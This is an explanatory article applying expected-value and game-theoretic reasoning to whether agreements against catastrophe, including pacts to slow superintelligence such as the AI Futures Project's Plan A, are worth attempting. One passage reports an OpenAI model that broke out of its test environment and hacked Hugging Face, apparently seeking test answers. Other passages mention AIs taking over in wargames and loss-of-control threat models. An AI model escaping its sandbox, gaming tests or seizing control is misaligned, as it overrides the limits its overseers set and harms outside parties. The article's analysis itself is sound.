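# Expected-Value Reasoning About Unlikely Coordination to Avoid Catastrophe

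## The decision problem and the ideas needed to state it

Expected-value reasoning about unlikely coordination is a way of deciding whether to seek an agreement that would make a catastrophe less likely, when the agreement is unlikely to be reached. It belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Because an agreement needs other parties, it also draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence use it.

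Four villages farm the land below an old earth dam. Each owns a share of the water behind it and wants to keep that share for the dry season, so the reservoir stays full, which strains the dam. The council of one village, Weir, puts the chance that the dam will burst within ten years at 20%. If all four villages released some of their water each spring, the chance would fall to 5%. Weir could have its clerk spend a year seeking an agreement with the other three. The council expects them to refuse and puts the clerk's chance of success at 10%.

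The burst is the catastrophe. Leaving the clerk at home is the default path, and its 20% chance of a burst is the default risk (r0). Sending the clerk is a coordination attempt with a 10% chance of success (p). The 5% chance of a burst that remains after an agreement is the residual risk (r1). The failure risk (rF) is the chance of a burst after a failed attempt. Suppose it is also 20%, though a clerk who starts a quarrel could raise it.

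### Probability, utility and expected utility

The council's figures are degrees of belief, meaning how confident it is in each outcome. They can't be counted frequencies, since nobody can repeat the next ten years many times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes degrees of belief as a common interpretation of probability among expected utility theorists, though some prefer objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The figures must obey the same arithmetic under any of these interpretations. If the council assigns a burst a probability of 0.20, it must assign the dam's survival 0.80. If it sends the clerk, its probability of a burst must be 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.185.

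Utility measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. It need not be monetary or selfish. An agent may care about the neighbours' houses as much as its own. Suppose an intact valley has a utility of 100 and a flooded one has a utility of 0. To place the clerk's year on this scale, the council can ask how much it would let the probability of a flood rise to avoid the expense. If the answer is one percentage point, the expense counts as a loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

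The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where o runs over the outcomes. Leave aside for the moment the water that an agreement would cost. Staying at home then has an expected utility of 0.80 × 100 = 80. Sending the clerk has 0.815 × 100 − 1 = 80.5. The council should send the clerk, on an errand that it expects to fail nine times in ten. Had the year cost 2 instead of 1, the figure would have been 79.5 and the clerk should have stayed at home. (The chance of success at which the two courses come out equal is the break-even chance, p*.)

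So the decision depends on how much worse a flood is than a wasted year, not only on which is worse. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it 4, so the advice reverses. Much of the dispute about unlikely agreements is about how much worse the catastrophe is than what is given up in trying to prevent it.

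The comparison is also counterfactual. The dam has an 81.5% chance of standing if the clerk makes an attempt, but it would have an 80% chance without one. The clerk's contribution is the reduction in the probability of a burst, 0.200 − 0.185 = 0.015. Assuming that no agreement ever causes a burst, this is the difference-making probability, which is the probability that the agent's act averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

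Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given the act". Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so an act can rate higher merely because it is evidence of a good outcome. For example, if villages that send clerks also tend to inspect their dams, a council that sends a clerk has some reason to expect its dam to be sound, even though the clerk's journey did not repair it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. The two theories usually agree, but they can disagree when the parties reason so similarly that one party's choice is evidence of another's. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right in those cases.

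Expected utility theory can be challenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and names four difficulties for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Two games that look alike

The council's one in ten was a guess about other people. To improve on it, the council has to ask what the others would gain by signing. A payoff table shows this for two villages, each of which either releases water or keeps it. Each cell gives Weir's payoff first and its neighbour's second, on a new scale. A village that keeps its water has a harvest worth 3. A fully relieved dam is worth 4 to each village.

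In the first version, every release makes the dam somewhat safer, and adds 2 for both villages whoever makes it.

| | Neighbour releases | Neighbour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weir releases | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Weir keeps | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the neighbour releases, Weir gets 5 by keeping and 4 by releasing. If the neighbour keeps, Weir gets 3 by keeping and 2 by releasing. Keeping is better for Weir either way. The neighbour is in the same position, so both keep and get 3, when they could have had 4 by both releasing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

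In the second version a half-relieved dam is no safer than a full one. The 4 arrives only if both villages release.

| | Neighbour releases | Neighbour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weir releases | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Weir keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now Weir does best to release if its neighbour releases and to keep if its neighbour keeps. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the same payoffs for two hunters who can take a stag together or a hare alone.

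The two games differ in their equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both villages keep their water. The trust dilemma has two, and everyone prefers the one in which both release it.

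*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning machines, attributes defection in the stag hunt to fear of an uncooperative partner, and defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. The remedies therefore differ. Suppose Weir makes a conditional commitment to release water if its neighbour does the same. In the stag hunt, Weir will want to keep that promise once the neighbour has released water, so the neighbour needs only to believe that Weir understands its own interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, Weir will want to break the promise, so something must make it comply. How confident each side must be before it cooperates depends on the payoffs.

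The main dispute is often over which table fits a real case. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, is a trust dilemma because the race endangers even its winner. Roussel and colleagues' model can produce either kind of game, depending on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, how far apart they are in capability and how much the winner stands to gain.

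### Who is choosing

Weir's council counted one set of losses, but agents differ in which losses they count, and this can change their decision. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that doing so would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state concerned above all with its own survival treats these outcomes as equally bad, so it compares 10% with 20% and builds. Someone who counts only human extinction would use the same probabilities but leave out Chinese dominance. If a Chinese system were also 10% likely to escape control, holding back would carry a risk of 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, compared with 10% for building.

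Companies must consider their market position and cannot bind their rivals by law. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which treats AI companies as the players, identifies distrust between them as one factor that worsens the problem, since a company that expects no reciprocity has less reason to hold back. Some in the industry reason that their own restraint would change nothing. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If he was right, that is a reason against stopping alone, but it doesn't settle whether he should have spent money and influence on getting everyone to stop.

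One person's effort is small, and so is its effect. A villager who spends her Sundays persuading the council might raise the chance of an agreement by one in a thousand, which lowers the danger by 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.00015. That reduction may not justify her Sundays if she counts only the value of her own house, but it may if she counts every house in the valley. A campaign combines many such efforts, so its organizers have to estimate what all of them together would change.

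### Three cases

Nuclear arms control has the longest record. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on those arms for the first time in decades. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was building up its own.

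A climate threshold is a level of warming beyond which some large change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, becomes very hard to stop. The Stanford entry on the prisoner's dilemma lists limiting fossil fuels as one of the problems in which cooperation brings little benefit until enough people take part, and then a great deal. A contributor who knew that one more contribution would be enough would have good reason to make it. In large groups hardly anyone can know this, and with too little information the game turns back into one where each individual always does better by not contributing.

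Agreements to slow the building of superintelligence are the newest case and the least tested. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed draft. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. States would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would let developers get round a limit on computation.

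Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and the new powers could serve authoritarian ends. They still judge the agreement "worth pursuing" because they think racing is more dangerous. They say the political will for it does not yet exist, so they offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

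### Desirable, likely, worth attempting

A joint halt raises three questions. The first is whether it is desirable, meaning that the world would be better with the agreement in force than with a race. The second is how likely the agreement is to come about. The third is whether a particular agent should try to bring it about, which depends on the first two answers, what the agent would give up by trying, and what would happen without its effort. People who argue about AI treaties often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

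One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the valley, the agreement was desirable but unlikely, and the attempt was still worthwhile by half a point. If the other three villages had been about to sign a pact anyway and bring Weir in, the agreement would have been desirable and likely, but the clerk's year of work would have been wasted.

For superintelligence, the claim that coordination is desirable has the widest support. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Critics mostly dispute that coordination is feasible, arguing that each state would do better to continue development. Even if they are wrong and coordination is feasible, it may not be likely, because a trust dilemma has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one.

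Recent diplomacy gives little reason to think a halt is likely. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that this may be close to the most the relationship can support. Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it, and quotes Trump as opposing anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

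None of this settles whether an attempt is worthwhile, and neither do the arguments that each side usually offers. When Scher and colleagues defend their draft by saying that racing is more dangerous, they compare success with the default path. A government deciding whether to use its influence to support the draft also needs to estimate the chance of success and the danger if the talks collapse. Their remark that even a 10% chance of extinction should move governments to act also leaves out these estimates. A high default risk leaves more room for improvement, but it doesn't determine how much an attempt would reduce that risk on average.

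The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects from the other side that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. A country that stopped alone would be like the village that releases its water alone, whose payoff is the 0 in the corner of the second table. A government doesn't run that risk by offering to stop only if China stops too, provided it can tell whether China has stopped.

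## The basic comparison and the break-even chance of success

Offering to stop only if a rival stops too still has a downside, and the rival will probably refuse. The minimum chance of acceptance that makes the offer worthwhile depends on three risks and the size of that downside. The council in the valley already has figures for all four.

### Deriving the threshold

Let V be the value of survival, and put the value of catastrophe at 0. The attempt costs c, which the agent pays whether or not it succeeds. Assume for now that nobody coordinates unless this agent makes the attempt. (When others are trying as well, the difference one agent makes is smaller.)

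On the default path the agent survives with probability 1 − r0, so

EU(default) = (1 − r0)V.

An attempt succeeds with probability p, which leaves a survival chance of 1 − r1. It fails with probability 1 − p, which leaves a survival chance of 1 − rF. So

EU(attempt) = [p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)(1 − rF)]V − c.

Subtracting the first from the second, and grouping what belongs to success and what belongs to failure, gives the advantage of the attempt:

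V[p(r0 − r1) − (1 − p)(rF − r0)] − c.

The first product in the brackets is the chance of success times how much success would reduce the risk. The second is the chance of failure times how much failure would increase it. For Weir's clerk, the formula gives 100 × (0.10 × 0.15 − 0.90 × 0) − 1 = 0.5, the same half point as before.

Setting this advantage to zero, dividing by V and solving for p gives the break-even chance:

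p* = (rF − r0 + c/V) / (rF − r1).

For the dam, p* is 0.01 / 0.15, or about 6.7%. The clerk's 10% chance of success is higher, so the clerk should go. Now suppose the clerk has a temper, and a failed mission would raise the chance of a burst from 20% to 21%. Then p* is 0.02 / 0.16 = 12.5%, and the clerk should not go. One percentage point of added danger reverses the decision because the mission would probably fail.

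V appears in the formula only as part of c/V. Raising the stakes therefore makes the cost matter less, but it does nothing to the harm of failure, since that harm is itself a risk of losing V. When the stakes are so large that c/V is close to zero, an attempt is worth making if

p / (1 − p) > (rF − r0) / (r0 − r1).

The left side is the odds of success. If success would remove twelve percentage points of risk for every one that failure would add, the odds must be better than 1 to 12, which means a chance of success above one in thirteen. This condition still applies when everything is at stake, because everything is also at stake if the attempt backfires.

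If c/V is greater than r0 − r1, p* exceeds 100% and the attempt is not worth making even if agreement is certain. If a failed attempt would lower the risk by more than c/V, perhaps because the talks lead to better dam inspections, p* is negative and the attempt is worth making even if it is sure to fail.

The comparison so far assumes that survival is worth the same with or without an agreement, so it leaves out the water that the villages would have to release and the medicines that a slowdown in AI would delay.

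### What favours a long shot

Four assumptions lower p*: the default risk is high, success would greatly reduce it, failure does no harm, and the attempt sacrifices little relative to V. Advocates of an unlikely agreement tend to hold all four, but each needs its own evidence.

Someone who thinks that catastrophe is 98% likely, and that an agreement would lower the chance only to 93%, stands to gain five percentage points from success. Weir's council starts from 20% and stands to gain fifteen points, so it has a stronger case for negotiating even though it thinks catastrophe is less likely.

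It is easy to assume without noticing that failure is harmless, because people often imagine that things will go on as before if a negotiation fails. The assumption matters more when success would reduce the risk by less. If failure slightly increases the risk, each percentage point it adds raises p* by about 1/(r0 − r1) points, before counting costs. That is 1.7 points if success would cut the risk by 60 points, and 12.5 if it would cut it by 8. An agent who thinks the danger is modest therefore has much more reason to worry about making it worse.

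A c/V of 0.01 is high, because it means an agent would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe to avoid the expense of an attempt. Few governments would accept that risk to avoid a round of diplomacy. For most real attempts at the scale of nations, the harm of failure is likely to matter more than the expense.

### An unlikely plan that its authors recommend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is a good case for trying the formula because the group recommends it, thinks it unlikely, and has estimated both its chance of happening and the danger that would remain. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new one, told year by year, the American and Chinese governments act, and superintelligence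 arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though "plausible enough to aim for".

The deal at its centre does not require either side to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Developers would publish their training research. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts while those systems worked on how to make their successors safe. The halt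 in Scher and colleagues' draft is stricter and might last for decades. The AI Futures Project fears that a complete halt would collapse before anyone had solved the safety problem.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, Kokotajlo said the authors' guesses for the chance that governments "actually do Plan A, or something like it" ranged from about 5% to 20%. He put the chance of total catastrophe if they do so at about 15%, though the authors disagree about this too. He compared it to making everyone play Russian roulette, but still considers the plan the least bad available.

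By 3 August Kokotajlo had revised his forecast. On a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and national security outlet, host Kevin Frazier reported that Kokotajlo had raised his probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability of "Plan D", an unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. Frazier linked the change to a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo's earlier 15% probability that Plan A will happen is separate from the 15% probability of catastrophe if it does.

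The estimates include a residual risk of 15% and a range for p, but no default risk. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under present conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers, which is consistent with any default risk above 50%. If the default risk is, for illustration, 75% and failure is harmless, an attempt with a 5% chance of success lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.03, or three percentage points. With c/V at 0.01, the break-even chance of success is 0.01 / 0.60, about 1.7%. Even the lowest estimate of p is well above that.

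The table varies the assumptions. Its rows are illustrations, not forecasts. In the last column, the cost is 1% of V.

| Default risk (r0) | Residual risk (r1) | Failure risk (rF) | p* before costs | p* with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 75% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15% | 77% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 15% | 80% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| 98% | 93% | 98% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 12.5% |
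| 10% | 2% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

With two percentage points of added danger, a 5% chance of success is barely enough to justify the attempt. With five points, 5% is too low, though Kokotajlo's 18% is still enough. In the bottom row, where the default risk is 10%, two points of added danger raise the break-even chance to the top of the authors' range, even if the attempt requires no other sacrifice. An agent with those beliefs should not attempt Plan A, although success would remove four fifths of the danger.

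The authors' estimates of 5–20% don't fit the formula well because they forecast whether Plan A will happen, which already allows for the chance that no government tries it, while p is the chance of success given an attempt. If Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that the US government would make a serious attempt, and that the plan could not succeed without one, his 18% would imply a 36% chance of success given an attempt.

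The other problem is that the authors use "default" for Plan D, the race, which is only one of the things that could happen without the attempt. Kokotajlo's August figures leave 62% for outcomes other than Plan A and Plan D, including "Plan C", in which the United States slows down by a few months while keeping its lead, and "Plan B", in which it also sabotages Chinese projects. The default risk has to average over all the outcomes possible without the attempt. This matters when news arrives, because the same event can raise the chance of an agreement and make the alternative less reckless. Suppose the summer's events raised p from 15% to 18% but also lowered the default risk from 75% to 65%. The attempt would then be worth 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09, the same as before (0.15 × 0.60).

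The 15% is the chance of catastrophe given that governments do Plan A, so it should already cover the danger that they follow the treaty for four years and then abandon it. Adding that danger to the failure risk would count it twice. Abandoning the treaty would be dangerous because data centres built during the slowdown would make a resumed race faster. The proposed safeguard is to make sure the new centres are destroyed if the deal breaks down, by fitting them with remote kill switches or building them where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo thinks the world would then be "at least not worse" off than if there had never been a deal. That judgement depends on the centres actually being destroyed, in the middle of a crisis, without starting a war.

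### What the critics dispute

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects responses from researchers, journalists and the plan's own contributors. Most of the objections amount to assigning a different value to one of the numbers above.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He adds that the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor execution, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal without the rest. The second point supports the argument more than the first, because the formula sorts every attempt into success or failure, whereas a real campaign might end with a modest inspection regime. If that happened in one failed attempt out of ten, and cut the risk by 20 percentage points when it did,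 the average failure risk would be 73% instead of 75%. With the cost at 1% of V, p* would be below zero, so the campaign would be worth running even with no chance of full success. This result depends on whether partial measures do reduce the risk, and an inspection regime could conceivably reassure governments without making anybody safer.

Marius Hobbhahn, who works on detecting deception by AI systems, had the opposite first reaction: "too many low probability things have to go right". A plan that needs five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, has a 7.8% chance overall, or 3.1% if each step has a 50% chance. Both figures are above the 1.7% in the first row of the table, so the objection is a reason not to try only when combined with some claim about cost or harm. Hobbhahn later reconsidered, writing that he had taken the long list of requirements to mean that the plan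 was unrealistic, when it might only mean that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan anyone has.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give too low an answer, because the steps in Plan A are not independent. Kokotajlo names a major deal with China, a real slowdown of the companies and complete research transparency as its unlikely elements, with transparency probably the least likely. But a government frightened enough to do one of these is more likely to do the others. Much of the scenario is also optional. Kyle Corbitt, another critic, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, as the scenario describes. He may well be right, but the negotiators could then pick another country. A detailed scenario is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere, but the 5–20% estimate was for Plan A "or something like it", which allows for some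 details to be different.

Alexander's defence of publishing an unlikely plan also relies on the steps happening together. He cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's forum announcement, one commenter makes a similar point using the card player's idea of playing to one's outs, which means preparing for the unlikely futures in which luck turns when the situation is dire. This is sound advice for an agent whose effort makes no difference in the other futures, but it doesn't show that the lucky future is likely enough to justify the preparation, so p* is still needed. It does suggest that c may be small, since writing a plan in advance takes far less effort than negotiating one.

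Other critics reject the default risk. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start, because he doesn't accept that superintelligence would bring anything like unlimited power. thezvi thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon but concedes that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and say so. Alexander makes a similar concession, writing that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. Between those positions are people who put the chance of losing control at about 10%. Kokotajlo replied to them on the Lawfare podcast that even 10% is pretty scary. I agree, but the last two rows of the table show that at 10% the plan needs a 12.5% chance of success if failure is harmless and 30% if it isn't. Somebody who accepts a 10% risk and the authors'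 own odds could reasonably reject the plan.

Some more pessimistic critics dispute the estimate of residual risk. Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the treaty draft, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen spelled out, but doubted that it would work. He expects people who study AI safety with the help of AIs to reach wrong answers and proceed. He hopes the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders shut everything down. The commenter who recommended playing to one's outs gives a 98% chance of extinction or lost control if research continues much as it has, and thinks that regulating it while letting it continue would hardly help. The fourth row of the table roughly represents that outlook. These critics disagree with Plan A about how much it would reduce the risk, so a higher estimate of the chance that Beijing will sign would not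 resolve the dispute.

The limited evidence on how far a deal would cut the risk comes mostly from games. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, as he recalls, governments restricted computing power without opening up the research, learned little about safety in the years they had gained, and then elected or appointed leaders who lifted the restrictions, after which AIs took over. Since the person playing the AIs often decides whether they are loyal, the results can't measure how far a deal would cut the risk. They are more useful for finding ways a signed deal could still end badly, which is a reason not to set r1 very low.

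In Kokotajlo's published scenario, nothing serious happens until the deal with China. After criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo and others, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests limiting AI companies to spending about 20% of their computing power on research and training, where they now spend perhaps half, and guesses that this might slow progress by a quarter or a half. A country that had already accepted such a limit would make a more convincing offer, so p should rise. Some of the slowdown would also survive a Chinese refusal, which could put the failure risk below the default risk. The American Enterprise Institute's objection to unilateral restraint is a reason to expect a higher failure risk, since a refusal would leave China closer to the lead. Kokotajlo expects that effect to be small, because much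 of China's progress comes from copying America's and would slow down with it.

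## What survival, catastrophe and delay are worth

The break-even formula gives every surviving future the same value, V. Two governments could agree on all the risks and the chance of success and still disagree about whether to attempt coordination. They might count different people in V, or one might expect a successful agreement to leave the world poorer or less free.

### Fixing the scale

Utility has no natural zero or unit. The council in the valley gave a flood 0 and an intact valley 100, but it could equally have used −50 and 250. On that scale, the clerk's year counts as a loss of 3 instead of 1. Staying at home scores 0.80 × 250 + 0.20 × (−50) = 190, and sending the clerk scores 0.815 × 250 + 0.185 × (−50) − 3 = 191.5. The advantage of sending the clerk grows from 0.5 to 1.5 only because each unit is a third of its former size.

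You can replace every utility U with a + bU, as long as b is positive. Because probabilities sum to 1, each act's expected utility changes from EU to a + b × EU, so the acts keep their order. The ratio between two differences in utility also stays the same. This makes c/V meaningful, because it is the utility lost by trying divided by the gap between survival and catastrophe, which is 1/100 on one scale and 3/300 on the other.

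In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) calls setting the utility of death to zero a "free normalization". The gap in utility between death and an ordinary life can't be chosen arbitrarily, so Jones estimates it from how much money people will give up to avoid danger. A typical American estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or about $250,000 per year, which is roughly six times an average person's annual consumption.

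### Whose lives count

Suppose a government restrains its own AI companies for ten years while it seeks an agreement, and this costs each citizen 5% of consumption, or $20,000 in all. The default risk of catastrophe is 10% and the residual risk is 2%. The government could value survival in at least three ways.

One way to value survival is to count only the people now alive, at $10 million each. Another is to count everyone who will ever live but discount future welfare at a constant annual rate. If the population and its welfare stay constant, $250,000 a year is then worth $250,000 divided by the discount rate. A third way is to count the whole future without a discount. If humanity lasts a million years at its present size, that comes to $250 billion for each person alive today.

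| What counts | V per person | c/V | p* if failure is harmless | p* if failure adds one point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | $10 million | 0.2% | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| All welfare, discounted at 2% a year | $12.5 million | 0.16% | 2% | 12.9% |
| All welfare, discounted at 5% a year | $5 million | 0.4% | 5% | 15.6% |
| A million years, undiscounted | $250 billion | 0.000008% | 0.0001% | 11.1% |

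If failure is harmless and the chance of success is 3%, the government should make the attempt unless it discounts at 5%. At that rate, welfare 40 years from now counts for about a seventh of welfare today, so all of humanity's future is worth less than the undiscounted lives of people alive today. The last column is much less sensitive to the choice, since a larger V does not offset the harm of failure.

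The interests of people alive today may be enough to justify heavy government spending on preventing extinction, though advocates often appeal to future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year if only people now alive count, and 29.5% if one future generation is included. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the draws, usually because the risk was low or hard to reduce.

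Spending money reliably reduces risk in that model, whereas an attempt at coordination might not reduce it at all. Even so, a 5% chance of removing half a percentage point of risk would be worth 0.05 × 0.005 × $10 million = $2,500 to each American, or about $850 billion to all of them. Diplomacy costs far less than that, though restraining an industry might not.

### What delay costs the living

People also die during a delay, about 170,000 every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which Kokotajlo used for Plan A.

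The simplest version of the argument compares two remaining life expectancies. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If building superintelligence at once would make this possible, but with a probability x of killing everybody, it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. That holds for any x below 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

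That calculation compares building now with never building. Most agreements would postpone superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the danger. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the launch risk starts at x0 and shrinks at a continuous rate s, the delay that gives the longest expected life is

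t* = (1/s) × ln[x0(m0 + s) / (m0 − m1)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting about nine years. A starting risk of 20% justifies eight months, and 10% justifies no delay at all.

Suppose a treaty imposes a ten-year delay. If the risk starts at 50%, ten years of research bring it down to 17%, and expected remaining life rises from 700 years to about 909, even after counting the people who die during the delay. If the risk starts at 10%, it falls to 3.5%, but expected remaining life also falls, from 1,260 years to about 1,061. An agent who puts the initial risk at 10% and cares only about the expected years of life of people now alive should not want this treaty, even if every government is ready to sign it.

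One more symbol brings this into the basic comparison. Let d be the value that survivors lose because coordination succeeded. If failure does no harm, the advantage of an attempt becomes

p[(r0 − r1)V − (1 − r1)d] − c.

Successful coordination is worth having only if d/V, the fraction of survival's value lost to delay, is below (r0 − r1)/(1 − r1), where r0 is the default risk and r1 is the residual risk. This limit doesn't depend on the chance of success. It is 8.2% for a default risk of 10% and a residual risk of 2%, and 71% for Plan A's illustrative risks of 75% and 15%. Using Bostrom's lifespans, a ten-year delay reduces expected years from 1,400 to about 1,099, a loss of 21%. The delay is therefore worthwhile with the Plan A risks but not with the lower ones.

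For someone who counts a million undiscounted years, a ten-year delay loses only 0.001% of V. But waiting is also risky, since a war or a pandemic could end humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such background risks against the one-off risk of deploying AI. The best time to deploy is when another year of waiting would add as much background risk as it would remove from deployment. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a deployment risk of a few per cent, and noted that selfish actors should accept more.

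### Riches and years

The harm from delaying AI depends on what AI would provide, and extra wealth matters less than extra years of life. Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, γ.

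When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same utility, and society should accept a risk of up to 35%. When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling and the limit falls to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, delivered immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29% with 10% growth and γ still at 2, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death and their benefit has no ceiling.

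Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With very little discounting, Jones's limit on that risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, because there is more to lose. If AI also lowers the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% limit comes from comparing the use of AI with never using it, so it isn't a strong argument for haste. After a ten-year pause, nearly all of those generations would still get their longer lives. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* tests pauses, and an August 2025 correction reports that some were optimal, which an error in the original code had hidden.

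Many readers dispute Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent. He is 58 and fears being killed by AI before 65, though on Bostrom's account older people generally have more to gain from faster development. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic says the paper's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral problems, and predicts that people will cite it as support for going faster anyway. The reply is that existing people's interests are only one part of a plausible ethical view, but it is still useful to work out what each part implies.

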